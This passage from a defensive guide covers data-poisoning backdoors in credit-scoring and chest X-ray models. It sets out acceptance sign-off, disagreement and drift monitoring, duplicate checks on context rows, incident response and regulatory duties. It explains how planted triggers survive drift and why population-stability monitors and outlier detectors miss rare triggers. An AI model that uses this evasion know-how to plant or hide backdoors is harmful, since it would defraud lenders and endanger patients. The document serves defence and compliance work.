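Three people should sign each file. The person responsible for the data signs the account of where it came from, and a validator who didn't build the model signs the test results. The head of credit risk or the clinician responsible for patient safety signs to accept the remaining doubt, because their department will have to deal with the consequences. The project manager shouldn't sign for any of them, because project managers usually have a deadline to meet.

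The organisation should refuse the model if nobody can identify who collected an influential part of the data, or if nobody can explain why a suspicious pattern changes predictions. It should also refuse if the model learned a seeded trigger that an outsider could present, the pipeline missed it, and no later safeguard would limit the harm. A narrower use may still be acceptable, as in the hospital's case. The exact limits are a judgement about harm that no experiment can settle.

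Reese and colleagues recommend that a dedicated team or certification body test models before they enter critical use. They also advise organisations to filter inputs and monitor models afterwards, because no single safeguard is enough.

### Checking inputs and comparing models

Input checks should apply the same limits to new applications as to training rows. A lender can also flag any application whose combination of values was rare in the training data and nearly always carried the same label. A hospital can check that each scan came directly from a known scanner and still has a valid signature. These checks work best on fixed triggers and will usually miss a faint change spread over many columns or pixels.

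Comparing the model's answers with those of a simpler reference model requires no knowledge of the trigger. A lender might use a scorecard trained only on verified loans. The reference model must not be trained on the suspect data, even if its design is different. CatBack's success on XGBoost showed that a different design is not enough protection.

The two models will often disagree for harmless reasons. Suppose they disagree on 800 of 10,000 applications a month, or 8%. If 20 applications carry a trigger and the models disagree on all of them, the total rises by about 18, which is within the normal monthly variation of about 27. But if all 20 came through one broker with 200 applications, that broker's disagreements would rise from about 16 to 34, an increase of almost five times the broker's normal variation. The lender should count disagreements separately for each broker and branch,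 and concentrate on cases where the main model approves a loan that the scorecard would reject.

Abtahi and colleagues propose a more elaborate version for hospitals, called MEDLEY, which runs several different models on the same case. It first measures how often the models normally disagree, since even expert radiologists disagree on about 3% to 5% of cases. Staff then look for increases in disagreement concentrated in one patient group or period. If one vendor's model departs from the others, staff investigate that model. If all the current models agree but differ from earlier versions, medical practice may simply have changed.

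That last inference is risky if every current model was retrained on the same poisoned archive. Abtahi and colleagues rely on models that differ in where their data came from as well as in design, which a hospital with one archive may not be able to arrange. They also state that nobody has validated MEDLEY for this purpose, and that its computing requirements, false alarms and burden on clinicians are unknown.

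They also suggest using models whose outputs must obey known limits. Their example, Dynasmile, converts video of a patient's smile into 13 points on the face and eight measurements, so software can reject anatomically impossible results. Such limits protect a pneumonia classifier less, because "no pneumonia" is always a possible answer.

### Human review and outcome audits

Reviewing disagreements won't find a trigger that fools both models, so reviewers should also check some cases at random, though this finds rare attacks slowly. If 20 of a lender's 10,000 monthly applications contain the trigger and the lender reviews a random 1%, it has only an 18% chance of reviewing at least one of the 20. As with X-rays, the reviewer should judge each case before seeing the model's answer.

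An outcome audit compares predictions with what eventually happened. The lender looks for brokers or unusual combinations of values with far more defaults than predicted, and the hospital looks for patients whose pneumonia was confirmed soon after the model reported a normal scan. These audits can reveal attacks that got past every earlier check, but loans may take a year or more to default. An audit also can't tell whether a backdoor caused a rejection, because the rejected applicant never gets a chance to repay, and it may miss patients whose pneumonia is later diagnosed at another hospital.

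### Why drift monitors can miss a rare trigger

Many organisations already monitor drift, meaning changes in the inputs over time. Lenders often use the population stability index. For each band $i$ of a column, it compares the share of recent applications $a_i$ with the share in the training data $e_i$:

$$\mathrm{PSI}=\sum_i (a_i-e_i)\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

Suppose 10% of training loans were for home improvement, and 20 applications containing the backdoor trigger raise that share to 10.2% among 10,000 recent applications. The population stability index is then about 0.00004. A common alarm level is 0.1, which is more than 2,000 times as high.

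Monitoring pairs of columns is more sensitive than monitoring single columns. If two applications a month normally combine renting with home improvement, a rise to 22 would be obvious, but a rise to five could easily be chance, because about one harmless pair in 19 with the same average would reach five or more in any given month. An attacker who needs only three loans could therefore remain hidden. Verified data provides a better baseline than the training data, which may already contain enough poisoned rows with the pair to make it look normal.

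Real drift doesn't reliably disable a backdoor. Tajalli and colleagues changed a random quarter of the values in each test row without retraining the model. Clean accuracy fell by between 16 and 47 percentage points, but the CatBack attack still succeeded at least 91% of the time. A drift monitor might well raise an alarm, and the usual response would be to retrain the model.

The table compares attack success rates at a 2% poisoning rate, including those from the retraining experiment described earlier. In that experiment, each categorical value in the shifted columns was replaced with the rarest category in its column, and numeric values were shifted by 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations and then scaled up by 10% to 30%.

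| Dataset and model | No drift | Drift, no retraining | Drift and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census, TabNet | 97% | 91% | 19% |
| Census, SAINT | 93% | 96% | 99% |
| Forest cover, TabNet | 99.99% | 99% | 24% |
| Forest cover, SAINT | 99.97% | 92% | 92% |

Retraining may have removed the backdoor from TabNet completely. The target class made up about 24% of the census table and 49% of the forest-cover table, so a clean model might assign similar shares of the rows to it anyway. Clean accuracy after retraining was 84% to 92% in all four cases, so a lender relying on this measure would have judged every model sound, even though the backdoor survived in SAINT.

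Tajalli and colleagues conclude that scheduled retraining can remove triggers over time. Their results support this for one of two models, under one attack setting and artificial drift. The poisoned rows also stayed in the training table, so the model could relearn the backdoor each time it was retrained.

### Protecting context rows

Tabular foundation models need extra protection when they read their context from a working database at the moment of prediction. According to Alparslan, this can happen when a model runs inside a database, when an AI agent assembles the context, or when software retrieves the rows most similar to each new case. With retrieval, a false row that exactly copies the new case is especially dangerous, because no other row can be more similar to that case.

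The first of three safeguards Alparslan proposes is access control. Only people who need to record cases should have write access to the context's source, and access to the software that selects the rows should be just as limited. A lender can also require a second person to match a loan's outcome with the payment ledger before the loan enters the context. This makes the context slower to reflect new conditions but prevents an employee from adding a false row minutes before a decision.

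The second safeguard is a record of the context behind each prediction, including its source and the version of the selection software. Without this record, nobody could reproduce a decision once an attacker had deleted the false row. The lender can store each version of a row once, in a log that allows only additions, and save a list of version numbers for each prediction. This avoids the waste of saving 2,400 full rows for every application.

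The third is to search the context for exact duplicates of each new row before predicting. In Alparslan's experiments, this found every false copy. Without an attack, it flagged 2% of rows on average, but the rate ranged from none of 3,000 consumer-credit rows and 0.1% of credit-card payments to 29% of mammography rows.

If the alarm covered only duplicates with conflicting labels, it would miss most false copies, because they have no genuine duplicate to conflict with. It would also raise false alarms, since all the mammography duplicates had conflicting labels without any attack. Automatically deleting every duplicate would remove genuine ones, which help prediction. When Alparslan added one correctly labelled copy, it corrected 79% of TabICL's wrong predictions and 84% of TabPFN's. A lender could instead run the prediction with and without the duplicates and send the case to a person if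 the result changes.

The duplicate check misses a row that differs from the application by one dollar. Searching for near matches would catch that row but raise more false alarms. Comparing columns would also miss a row that might be close to the application only in the model's internal representation. Access control is therefore more important than the duplicate check.

### Responding to a suspected backdoor

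The organisation should plan its incident response in advance, including who has the authority to switch the model off. That person shouldn't have to wait for proof of an attack. Any legal duty to report the incident applies alongside these steps.

1. Isolate the model. Stop its automatic decisions, pause retraining and suspend write access to the training data and context rows. If the context is live, copy it first, because an attacker could delete the false row within seconds.
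2. Preserve the evidence. Make read-only copies of the model, training data, code, random seeds, inputs, predictions and access logs, and record their hashes. Someone with no access to the original data should hold the copies, since the attacker may be an employee.
3. Fall back to a safer method. The previous model is suitable only if its training data excludes the suspect records. Otherwise, the lender can use a scorecard built on verified loans, and the hospital can have radiologists read scans without the model. Reviewing 10,000 applications by hand at 20 minutes each would take over 3,300 hours a month, so the lender should have the scorecard ready in advance.
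4. Trace the affected decisions. Run the saved inputs through a model trained without the suspect data and list the cases where the answer changes. If investigators know the trigger, they can start with the cases that contain it. If they don't, the hospital should start with recent scans that the suspect model called normal, because those patients may still benefit from treatment.
5. Retrain from fresh parameters after removing the suspect records. Add the discovered trigger to the seeded tests, run them again and complete a new acceptance file before the model returns to use.

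If the investigators can't identify the suspect records, they should exclude everything from the same supplier, branch or employee account. If a lender can't narrow the source down that far, it should keep using its scorecard until it has enough verified loans to train a replacement.

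## Meeting the requirements of medical and financial regulators

Regulators expect the builders of clinical and financial models to know where their data came from, test what they build and supervise their suppliers. A few regulatory texts mention data poisoning, but the main EU and US ones don't prescribe a backdoor test or limit how often a trigger may work. An organisation therefore has to choose its own evidence and explain why it is enough.

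### Law, guidance and voluntary standards

A law binds everyone it covers, and breaking it can lead to a fine or an order to withdraw a product. Guidance describes how a regulator thinks an organisation can meet its duties, and usually allows other methods. A voluntary standard has no legal force unless a law or contract refers to it.

The table sorts the main texts by status. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks.

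| Text | Status | How it covers a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Binding, but high-risk duties start in 2027 and 2028 | Mentions data poisoning |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | As above | Duties on the origin, labelling and quality of data |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Binding | Duties on software safety and information security |
| US law on connected medical devices | Binding | Duty to keep the device secure |
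| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Recommendations, issued as a draft in January 2025 | Mentions data poisoning |
| Health Sector Coordinating Council guidance | Voluntary | Mentions model poisoning |
| US guidance on model risk at banks | Not enforceable | Data quality, validation, vendors |
| OCC framework for bank examiners | Creates no new requirements | Mentions data poisoning, mainly for generative AI and AI agents |
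| Bank of England's SS1/23 | Supervisory expectations | Data quality, independent validation |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Binding | Data integrity, suppliers, incidents |
| Singapore's AI risk guidelines | Supervisory expectations, starting in October 2027 | Data governance, testing, cybersecurity |

### The EU AI Act and its new dates

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists some of these by use, including models that assess the creditworthiness of individuals. A pneumonia classifier is usually high-risk because it is a medical device that an independent assessor, called a notified body, must examine before the manufacturer can sell it.

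The Annex III entry on credit excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so a bank could have to meet Articles 10 and 15 for the model that scores individual borrowers but not for the one that checks payments. Yet a fraud ring can influence the labels of a fraud model more easily than those of a loan-default model. The entry also doesn't cover models that score companies.

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties have not started yet. The AI Omnibus, an amending regulation that entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). National Law Review (2026) reports that the start date for credit assessment moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The same article lists medical devices among the products that EU safety law already covers. CADE Project's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European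 Union* gives August 2, 2028 as the start date for that group, so lenders have eight months less than device manufacturers.

The delay doesn't extend to other EU laws. According to its full title, given in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the regulation amends the AI Act and two other laws, on civil aviation and machinery. The Medical Device Regulation is not among them, so its safety and reporting duties continue to apply.

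The AI Act generally applies to high-risk systems already in use before its rules for them take effect only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A lender can't safely assume that an old model stays exempt after yearly retraining, particularly if the retraining adds new columns or a new supplier's data.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act sets data requirements for the provider, which is roughly the organisation that develops a system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A lender that builds a credit model for itself counts as a provider. The provider must manage its training, validation and test data in a way that suits the model's purpose. This covers, in particular, the data's origin, how it was collected, and preparation steps such as labelling, cleaning and merging. The datasets must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors.

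A data map and a signed history of changes are natural evidence for the part about origin. The part about errors is less useful against a careful attacker, because a table with clean-label poisoning could satisfy an auditor who looks for wrong labels.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It is the clearest binding rule on the subject because it calls for measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for "attacks trying to manipulate the training data set (data poisoning)". These measures should also cover model poisoning, which the article describes as tampering with pretrained components, and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

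The article qualifies this list with "where appropriate" but doesn't define the phrase. A lender that trains only on its own loans might argue that screening is unnecessary. That argument would be hard to defend for a lender that buys a fifth of its rows from another company, because published experiments have planted backdoors by poisoning far smaller shares of the training data.

Article 15 also refers to resilience against "unauthorised third parties". That phrase describes an outside hacker better than an employee with permission to edit records, although insiders have the easiest access to training data. A cautious builder would treat insiders as covered, since Article 10 applies to the data whoever altered it.

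The Act requires technical documentation to describe where the training data came from, how the provider labelled and cleaned it, and what cybersecurity measures are in place. It gives outlier detection as an example of a cleaning method. However, the outlier detector Isolation Forest found no CatBack rows in the earlier tests, so a lender could document its use of an outlier detector and still have no evidence that its data is free of that attack.

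A provider of a credit-scoring model normally assesses its own compliance, whereas a notified body examines the imaging model. The lender should therefore take particular care to have someone other than the builder review the evidence. Providers that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, with the higher figure applying to large companies.

### Medical devices

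In the United States, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets binding cybersecurity requirements for devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. The manufacturer must have a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, maintain processes that keep the device reasonably secure, and list its software components. The list doesn't have to include training datasets, so it can be complete and still omit the poisoned data.

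The FDA's guidance on device cybersecurity recommends a threat model, an account of who could attack the device and how. It should cover risks from the supply chain and from updates as well as attacks on the finished product. A manufacturer can include the data map in the threat model and mark each route through which an outsider could add or relabel scans.

The FDA addresses poisoning more directly in its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. The draft recommends that manufacturers explain where their training and test data came from, how they labelled it and how they kept the two sets separate. Its cybersecurity section lists data poisoning as a threat to AI devices and mentions backdoors as a way to trigger biased behaviour later. The draft doesn't recommend a particular detector or number of trials. The FDA revises and finalises its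 guidance, so manufacturers should check the current version before preparing a submission.

If a manufacturer retrains a model every year, each significant change to the approved device could need a new FDA review. The manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan that describes the changes it expects to make, how it will make and test them, and their likely effects. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission each time.

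This arrangement speeds up improvements, but newly poisoned scans could reach the model through an update the FDA has not examined. The plan should therefore require the manufacturer to repeat the dataset checks and seeded tests for each update, and to keep the old version in use if any check or test fails. The plan should also state which suppliers it covers, because scans from an unknown uploader present a different risk from another year of data from the same hospital.

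The EU Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, including risk management and information security. It doesn't mention data poisoning. But a pneumonia classifier that reports a normal lung whenever a mark appears in the image is unsafe whatever the cause, so its manufacturer has to treat a known risk of backdoors like any other risk to patients. Because the state of the art changes, a manufacturer's ignorance of backdoors might have been excusable in 2017 but would be harder to excuse now.

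A hospital that builds a model only for its own patients can be exempt from much of the regulation. It still has to meet the general safety requirements, keep suitable documentation and show that no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. The exemption doesn't cover a model that the hospital passes to another legal entity, so hospitals that pool scans may not be able to share the resulting classifier under it.

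The US privacy law HIPAA, which can make tracing difficult, also requires hospitals to protect electronic health information from improper alteration. This duty covers a poisoned record in the archive even if the hospital never trains a model on it.

The health sector's guidance is more specific about the threat but has no legal force. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's Cybersecurity Working Group, a coalition of more than 400 health-care organisations, published AI security guidance in November 2025. According to Tamang, the guidance identifies model poisoning, data corruption and adversarial attacks as threats to AI-enabled medical devices that need their own incident response and secure design. A hospital can use it to justify spending on these checks, or make it binding on a supplier by citing it in a contract.

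US Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, may help smaller hospitals pay for security tools. Tamang notes that it directs agencies to improve access to cybersecurity tools for operators of critical infrastructure, explicitly including rural hospitals, and to determine whether federal grants can support AI-based vulnerability detection. The order doesn't mention data poisoning, so it doesn't support a claim that hospitals must screen training records.

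### Models at banks and other lenders

US banks organised their model validation around the guidance in SR 11-7 for 15 years. On April 17, 2026, three federal banking agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2, so bank policies that still cite SR 11-7 are out of date. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models.

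The new guidance applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to smaller banks with many or complex models. It sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies state that a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it. But they can still act if poor model risk management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice, so a bank that ignored clear signs of poisoning could not rely on the guidance being optional.

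The Federal Reserve text doesn't mention poisoning but covers it indirectly, through data quality, testing, validation and monitoring. The tests it suggests include checking accuracy on later loans and on rows held back from training, and a backdoored model can pass both.

The guidance recommends assessing risk across all of a bank's models as well as one at a time, because several may rely on the same data. Suppose a bank uses one purchased table to train its default model, set its credit limits and build the scorecard that checks both. Poisoned data in that table could affect all three, and the scorecard would no longer be an independent check.

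US supervisors do mention poisoning elsewhere. An OCC risk report lists "data poisoning issues" among the governance challenges from more advanced AI, as quoted in Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). On November 4, 2026, the OCC then published a framework that its examiners can use to assess "super intelligence", a term US federal agencies now use for AI. The framework lists data and model poisoning among AI-specific threats, according to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026).

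This document creates no new requirements, and Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) reports that the OCC considers it more applicable to generative and agentic AI, meaning systems that produce content or take actions on their own. The April guidance covers other models. US bank supervisors therefore put their explicit warning about poisoning in the document that applies less directly to ordinary credit models, such as a boosted-tree model for loan defaults.

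The OCC's framework can still help a bank decide how thoroughly to check a model. It sorts AI uses into four risk tiers based on seven factors, including provenance, the consequences of a decision and whether the bank can reverse it, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC's examples put real-time credit decisions in the highest tier and AI-assisted underwriting in the second.

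Both documents may apply to tabular foundation models. A model that takes context rows as input and returns only a probability of default appears to be non-generative, and therefore covered by the April guidance. If an AI agent chooses those rows from a live database, the agent fits better under the OCC's newer framework. The bank should assess the model and the agent together, because the agent's choice of rows can determine the model's output.

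In the United Kingdom, the Bank of England's SS1/23 has applied since May 2024 to banks permitted to use internal models to calculate regulatory capital. Its five principles cover identifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce the remaining risk. It sets out what supervisors expect but is not a detailed security standard. Banks should be able to show that their data suits the model's purpose. The principles also apply to models bought from vendors.

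DORA is binding and has applied to EU banks, insurers and many other financial firms since January 2025. It covers information technology security in general, including the authenticity and integrity of data. If someone alters a lender's loan table without permission, DORA covers the tampering even if the lender has not yet trained a model. DORA is less helpful against a fraud ring that puts a trigger on genuine loan applications, because no one has broken into a system or falsified its records.

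The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) published guidelines on AI risk management on October 7, 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026). Institutions must have oversight and risk-management systems ready by October 7, 2027, and controls over the model's life cycle a year later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Those controls include data governance, testing, cybersecurity and monitoring.

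The first phase already requires an inventory of AI systems, which should record the training data and the people accountable (The Straits Times, *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*, 2026). A lender could link each entry to the hash of the exact dataset version, then find every model trained on a supplier's table within minutes of discovering a problem. MAS also expects stricter controls for AI that makes credit decisions.

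MAS and 24 banks, insurers and other firms developed a non-binding toolkit that institutions can consult for examples. The Business Times' *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions* reports that it includes a 173-page operational handbook and case studies.

### Independent validation and outside suppliers

An independent validator can judge a model without having an interest in approving it. The Federal Reserve guidance calls this effective challenge, for which validators need the right expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the authority to get changes made.

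Each condition applies to backdoor testing. A credit-risk specialist may know nothing about trigger reconstruction, so the bank may need someone from its security team. An independent validator is well placed to choose the triggers for the seeded test. The validator also needs the power to block the model, because otherwise a failed test could be recorded without anyone acting on it.

The guidance states that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, not on how the organisation is structured, so a separate validation department doesn't guarantee good validation. A small lender could satisfy this principle by hiring an outside expert for a few days, provided the expert receives the training data as well as the finished model.

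The guidance treats purchased data as a vendor product, along with parameter values and complete models. Banks should understand how a vendor's model works and what data went into it, then monitor whether the model remains reliable. The agencies accept that a vendor may refuse to reveal its code, data or methods. Sullivan & Cromwell describes the new expectations for validating vendor models as more streamlined than the old ones. The change should reduce paperwork, but it doesn't make backdoors easier to find.

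The amount of evidence a buyer can collect depends on what the vendor provides.

| What the buyer receives | Checks it can run | What it needs from the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | Source comparison, screening, seeded tests, its own training | The original collector's name and the history of changes |
| Model and training data | All of the above, plus trigger reconstruction and retraining | The training code and settings |
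| Model only | Trigger reconstruction, tests on a trusted set | Evidence of the vendor's own data checks |
| Predictions only, through a web service | Tests on a trusted set, comparison with a reference model | The same evidence, plus notice of every model change |

In the last two rows, the buyer depends heavily on its contract. National Law Review suggests that banks add terms on incident notices, cooperation with investigations, audit rights and liability to their AI contracts. For a purchased dataset, a lender could also add the right to source comparisons discussed earlier and require the vendor to report any later discovery that someone had altered the data, even after the contract ends.

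DORA requires EU financial firms to include certain terms in contracts for information-technology services, including terms on protecting data. These services include data services that a supplier provides continuously through its systems. A daily credit-data feed probably qualifies, but a single purchased file may not. A lender has good reason to ask for the same protection in both cases, because one poisoned delivery can be enough to plant a backdoor.

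The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) states that financial institutions remain accountable for AI that third parties develop or operate. They should obtain sufficient assurance from their suppliers and add their own controls where that assurance falls short, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责* (2026). If the risk is still unacceptable, they should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service.

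### Shared names for attacks and tests

Security staff, model builders and regulators may describe the same attack in different words. The NIST taxonomy used in earlier sections gives them common definitions for poisoning, backdoors and evasion. It describes attacks and defences but does not certify models, so an organisation can't "comply" with it as it would with a law.

MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. Security teams already use a similar catalogue for ordinary computer attacks, which makes it easier to enter a poisoning test in their existing records. Tamang reports the chest X-ray experiment under three of its codes:

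- AML.T0020 covers poisoning the training data.
- AML.T0059 covers damaging the integrity of a dataset.
- AML.T0018 covers the lasting backdoor in the trained model.

If a lender's investigation finds 250 altered rows but the model never learned their trigger, the lender should record only the first two codes.

NIST also has a voluntary risk-management framework with four functions, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Decisions about who may approve or switch off the model belong under Govern, a data map under Map, a seeded test under Measure, and the response to an attack under Manage. The framework is useful for organising evidence, but an organisation can document all four functions without having tested any triggers.

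Tamang points out that ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, provides a policy structure but no technical evidence that a model is sound. A certificate shows that a supplier has a system for managing risks, but the buyer still needs to know which datasets the supplier checked and what it found.

ISO 14971 sets out a process for identifying a medical device's hazards, estimating and controlling their risks, and judging what risk remains. A manufacturer can include a backdoor in that process by recording the steps that lead from a poisoned scan to a missed diagnosis. The probability of such harm is hard to estimate because there are no confirmed public cases in deployed clinical models. The manufacturer can instead consider how many people have the access needed to poison the data, how many planted test triggers its checks miss, and whether a radiologist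 would catch the error.

Standards could eventually become more important in the EU, because a provider that follows an official harmonised standard for the AI Act is presumed to meet the duties it covers. Such a standard could specify tests for poisoning, which Article 15 does not. Until such a standard exists, an international standard can support a provider's argument that it complies, but doesn't create that presumption.

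### Matching requirements to evidence

The table matches the main requirements to the checks described earlier. No regulator has approved it, and an examiner may ask for more. The evidence can go into the acceptance file described in the previous section, so a lender or hospital doesn't need a separate set of tests for each regulator.

| Requirement | Suitable evidence | What the evidence can't show |
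|---|---|---|
| Know the origin and preparation of data (AI Act Article 10, FDA draft) | Data map with record counts, confirmation from the original collector, signed history of changes | Whether someone poisoned the data before the first signature |
| Keep errors low (Article 10, bank guidance) | Comparison of a random sample with source records, with an upper limit on false labels | Clean-label poisoning |
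| Take measures against poisoning (Article 15) | Screening results, seeded tests for each kind of trigger, comparison with a clean model | Protection against kinds of trigger that nobody planted |
| Manage device security risks (US and EU device law) | Threat model with every person who can alter scans or labels, test of which marks survive processing | The probability that someone will attack |
| Control approved model changes (FDA change plan) | Written limits on new data, repeat tests for each update, a rule for keeping the old version | Safety of changes outside the plan |
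| Validate independently (US guidance, SS1/23) | Seeded tests that the validator designed, signed decision to accept or refuse | Whether the validator thought of the right attacks |
| Supervise suppliers (US guidance, DORA, MAS) | Contract with audit rights, source comparison, tests on a trusted set | Backdoors planted by a vendor that controls the training |
| Monitor the model (all of the bank texts) | Disagreements with a reference model by broker or site, outcome audits | Very rare triggers |
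| Be able to investigate (AI Act, OCC framework) | Saved inputs and predictions, dataset hashes, versions of context rows, tested shutdown plan | Events from before record-keeping began |

Where possible, the evidence should include numbers that show its limits, such as how many triggers of each kind the validator planted, how many the pipeline found and how high the miss rate could still be. These give an examiner more to assess than the statement "The lender screened the data for poisoning." The examiner can then ask whether the possible miss rate is acceptable for the size of the loans.

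The AI Act generally requires providers to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months if they control the logs, unless another law requires longer. Six months is too short for a lender, which should keep its logs at least until it can audit the loans' outcomes, as far as privacy law allows.

### Reporting a suspected backdoor

No major reporting rule has a separate category for backdoors. Whether an organisation must report one depends on the harm it caused or could cause, and on whether someone altered protected data. Several deadlines can apply to the same event.

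| Rule and who reports | What has to be reported | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| FDA, manufacturer | A device may have contributed to death or serious injury, or has a malfunction likely to do so if it recurs | 30 calendar days, or 5 working days in some urgent cases |
| FDA, hospital | A device may have contributed to a patient's death or serious injury | 10 working days |
| EU Medical Device Regulation, manufacturer | A serious incident, including one that might have led to serious harm | 15 days, 10 for a death or unexpected serious decline, 2 for a serious public health threat |
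| EU AI Act, provider of a high-risk system | A serious incident | Usually 15 days, 10 for a death |
| DORA, financial firm | A major technology-related incident | First notice within 4 hours of classifying it as major and 24 hours of becoming aware of it |
| US banking rule, bank | A computer-security incident that has seriously disrupted the bank or is reasonably likely to | 36 hours after the bank determines this |
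| EU data protection law, organisation responsible for the data | A breach of personal data, including unlawful alteration, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware |

If a manufacturer finds that a small metal marker makes its classifier miss pneumonia, it may have to report this even if no patient has been harmed. In the United States it would report a malfunction, and in the EU an incident that might have led to harm. It doesn't have to prove that somebody planted the trigger.

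Where device law already requires a report, the AI Act requires one only for breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so it adds less for medical devices than the table suggests. A similar limit applies to high-risk systems from Annex III if their providers have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws. A backdoor that approves a fraud ring's loans harms the lender but probably wouldn't count as such a breach, while one that rejects applicants from a particular ethnic group might.

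For a bank, the first difficulty is deciding whether the event is serious enough to report. If the bank finds three hundred altered rows before training a model, they are unlikely to have disrupted its operations, so the 36-hour rule probably doesn't apply. The rule may apply if the bank has to stop all automatic lending because every available model was trained on those rows. DORA's criteria for a major incident also include the number of clients affected, data losses and economic impact.

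Data protection law can apply even when the model never learned the trigger. An employee who changes the diagnosis in real patients' records has altered personal data, and the hospital must consider whether the change puts those patients at risk. The risk to patients is much lower if the false diagnosis exists only in a training copy of the records that no clinician uses. Invented borrowers have no personal data to protect, although a fraudster may have built their records from real people's details.

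An organisation shouldn't wait for a complete explanation before sending its first report. Under DORA, an intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the first report, and a final report within a month of the intermediate one. The EU's device law and AI Act both allow the first report to be incomplete. A useful first report states when the organisation found the problem, which dataset and model are involved, what decisions the model could have affected and whether it is still running.

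Under the AI Act, a provider investigating an incident must also tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the cause. Repairing a suspect model by pruning its only copy could break this rule. The first two steps of the response plan described earlier, switching the model off and preserving a read-only copy, allow the investigation to continue without destroying evidence.

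A vendor may discover a backdoor before its customers do. The OCC's framework covers how vendors notify customers of AI-related incidents, and National Law Review recommends including incident-notification terms in contracts. A lender should specify a notification deadline in hours. A late notice may not make the lender miss its own reporting deadline, which often runs from when the lender learns of the event, but attackers can keep using the backdoor to get loans approved in the meantime.

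### What the rules leave to the organisation

Abtahi and colleagues write that clinical validation and regulatory approval rarely require tests of how well a model resists deliberate attacks. Article 15 of the AI Act will narrow this gap, but neither it, the FDA draft nor the US bank guidance sets a maximum attack success rate, a number of seeded trials or a poisoning rate at which a dataset becomes unacceptable.

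A single limit on how often a trigger can work may not suit every model. A 15% success rate might be tolerable in software that sorts scans for a radiologist but unacceptable in software that sends patients home. A fixed list of test triggers would go out of date, and vendors could train their models to pass it. But without a minimum standard for testing, a vendor can claim to have tested for poisoning after planting one impossible value in one column.

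An organisation can set its own limit by starting with the harm. The US guidance recommends closer oversight for models with a larger effect on the business, and a lender can estimate that effect for a backdoor. Let $N$ be the number of triggered applications a month, $A$ the share that succeed, $H$ the average loss on each and $T$ the number of months before discovery. The expected loss is

$$N\times A\times H\times T$$

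If 20 applications a month use the backdoor, 95% of them succeed, each costs the lender $5,000 and discovery takes 12 months, the lender loses $1.14 million. If it limits automatic approval to loans on which it can lose at most $1,000, the total falls to $228,000 or less, even though the backdoor is just as effective. Monthly audits that lead to discovery after six months instead of 12 would halve that loss. A hospital can estimate missed diagnoses in a similar way, but it shouldn't accept a low number merely because treatment after a missed diagnosis would be cheap.

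In April, the US banking agencies announced plans to ask for public comments on how banks manage the risks of AI, which Goodwin takes as a sign that formal guidance is coming. Steptoe notes that state bank supervisors published their own AI framework for examiners in September 2026. Lenders that have run seeded tests could give the agencies evidence they currently lack about how much such tests cost and how often the checks fail.

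Past regulatory decisions offer little help. Neither the April guidance nor the OCC's notice about it cites an enforcement case involving a backdoor, and no well-known approval of a clinical model appears to have depended on a test for one. Regulators may still have examined the question, since bank examinations are confidential and public summaries of device approvals leave out much of the security file. A manufacturer can ask the FDA for feedback on its proposed tests before making a submission, and a bank can discuss its plans with its examiner.
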